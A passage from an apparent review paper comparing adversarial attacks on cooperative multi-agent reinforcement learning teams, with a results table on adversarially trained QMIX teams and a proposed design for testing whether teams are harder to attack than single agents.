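Even so, an attacker that learns directly from the team reward appears to do better. On the same map, the sparse attack of Hu and Zhang needed only about 4.3 changed actions per game to make a QMIX team lose every time, while Wolfpack changes at most four and the team still won almost a third of its games. The gap is wider on 1c3s5z, where the sparse attack again needed only about four changed actions, all by the Colossus, whereas Wolfpack could change eight or more and the team still won 59.2% of its games. Wolfpack picks its first victim at random, so it often leaves the Colossus alone at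 the start. The two studies trained different teams, but a gap this large suggests that knowing which mistake hurts the team most works better than disturbing several agents on the basis of $Q_{tot}$.

### Ordinary and hardened teams

Lee, Hwang and colleagues also ran the attacks on teams trained to withstand interference. These figures are averages over the same six maps.

| Training | No attack | Random | EGA | Wolfpack |
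|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 98.7 | 78.6 | 69.6 | 39.4 |
| Against random changes | 99.3 | 89.4 | 76.9 | 63.5 |
| With a penalty for sensitivity to small changes (ERNIE) | 99.1 | 82.7 | 76.0 | 50.5 |
| Against EGA (ROMANCE) | 97.0 | 87.8 | 87.5 | 59.1 |
| Against Wolfpack (WALL) | 99.4 | 95.9 | 93.6 | 93.4 |

Teams trained against EGA won 87.5% of games under EGA but only 59.1% under Wolfpack. Testing them only with EGA would have made them look much safer than they were. Teams trained against random changes, which are simpler than EGA's single-agent attack, did slightly better under Wolfpack, winning 63.5%.

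Teams trained against Wolfpack did best in every column of the table, including those for the two attacks they had not trained against. This seems to contradict the finding that robustness does not carry over, but all three attacks replace actions, so the comparison doesn't show whether these teams would also withstand perturbed observations. It does show that attacks designed for teams are useful in practice, since they can expose weaknesses that simpler tests miss and make better training opponents.

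The interaction-breaking attack of Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) also targets cooperation between agents, but it can hide parts of their observations as well as change an action. Hiding an entry doesn't require a gradient, and it can change the input by much more than a small perturbation budget allows. A comparison with FGSM would therefore need to account for how noticeable the missing information is.

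### One agent and a team on the same task

All of these comparisons keep the team fixed and change the attack, so they can show which attack works best on a team, but not whether the team is harder to attack than a single agent. Testing that would require running the same attack on both, using the same task.

Among the experiments described so far, those on the Ant robot come closest to a direct comparison between single agents and teams. Sun and colleagues attacked it as a single agent, and Pham and colleagues as a team with one agent per leg. On the single agent, PA-AD lowered the reward by 8,267 points and random noise by 426, a ratio of about 19. On the team, with one victim, c-MBA lowered the reward by only six to nine times as much as noise did. The smaller ratio is consistent with teams being harder to attack, but the studies differ in too many other ways to establish this. The attack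 budget per input was 0.15 for the single agent and 0.05 for the team. PA-AD learns from the long-term reward, while c-MBA looks one step ahead. The attacker could also reach the whole robot in the single-agent study but only one leg in the team study.

A fair test would train one network to control all four legs of a robot and a team of four agents to control one leg each, with the same reward and equally good performance before the attack. The tester would also have to define an equal attack. A false sensor reading can affect every joint when it enters the single network, but in the team it affects only the agents that receive it. An attacker who may tamper with ten sensors therefore has more influence over the single network, even if both are equally sensitive to false readings. Letting the attacker alter every copy of those ten readings would reduce this difference but not eliminate it,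 because some agents may not receive them.

The tester could also run random noise, a greedy gradient attack and a learned attack on both versions, which would help to separate the obstacles. If the learned attack beat the greedy one by a wider margin on the team, that would suggest simple methods miss more of the harmful mistakes there. To test whether the team return is also harder to learn, the tester could count the practice episodes the learned attacker needs in each version to reach the same share of the damage that direct control of the actions can do.
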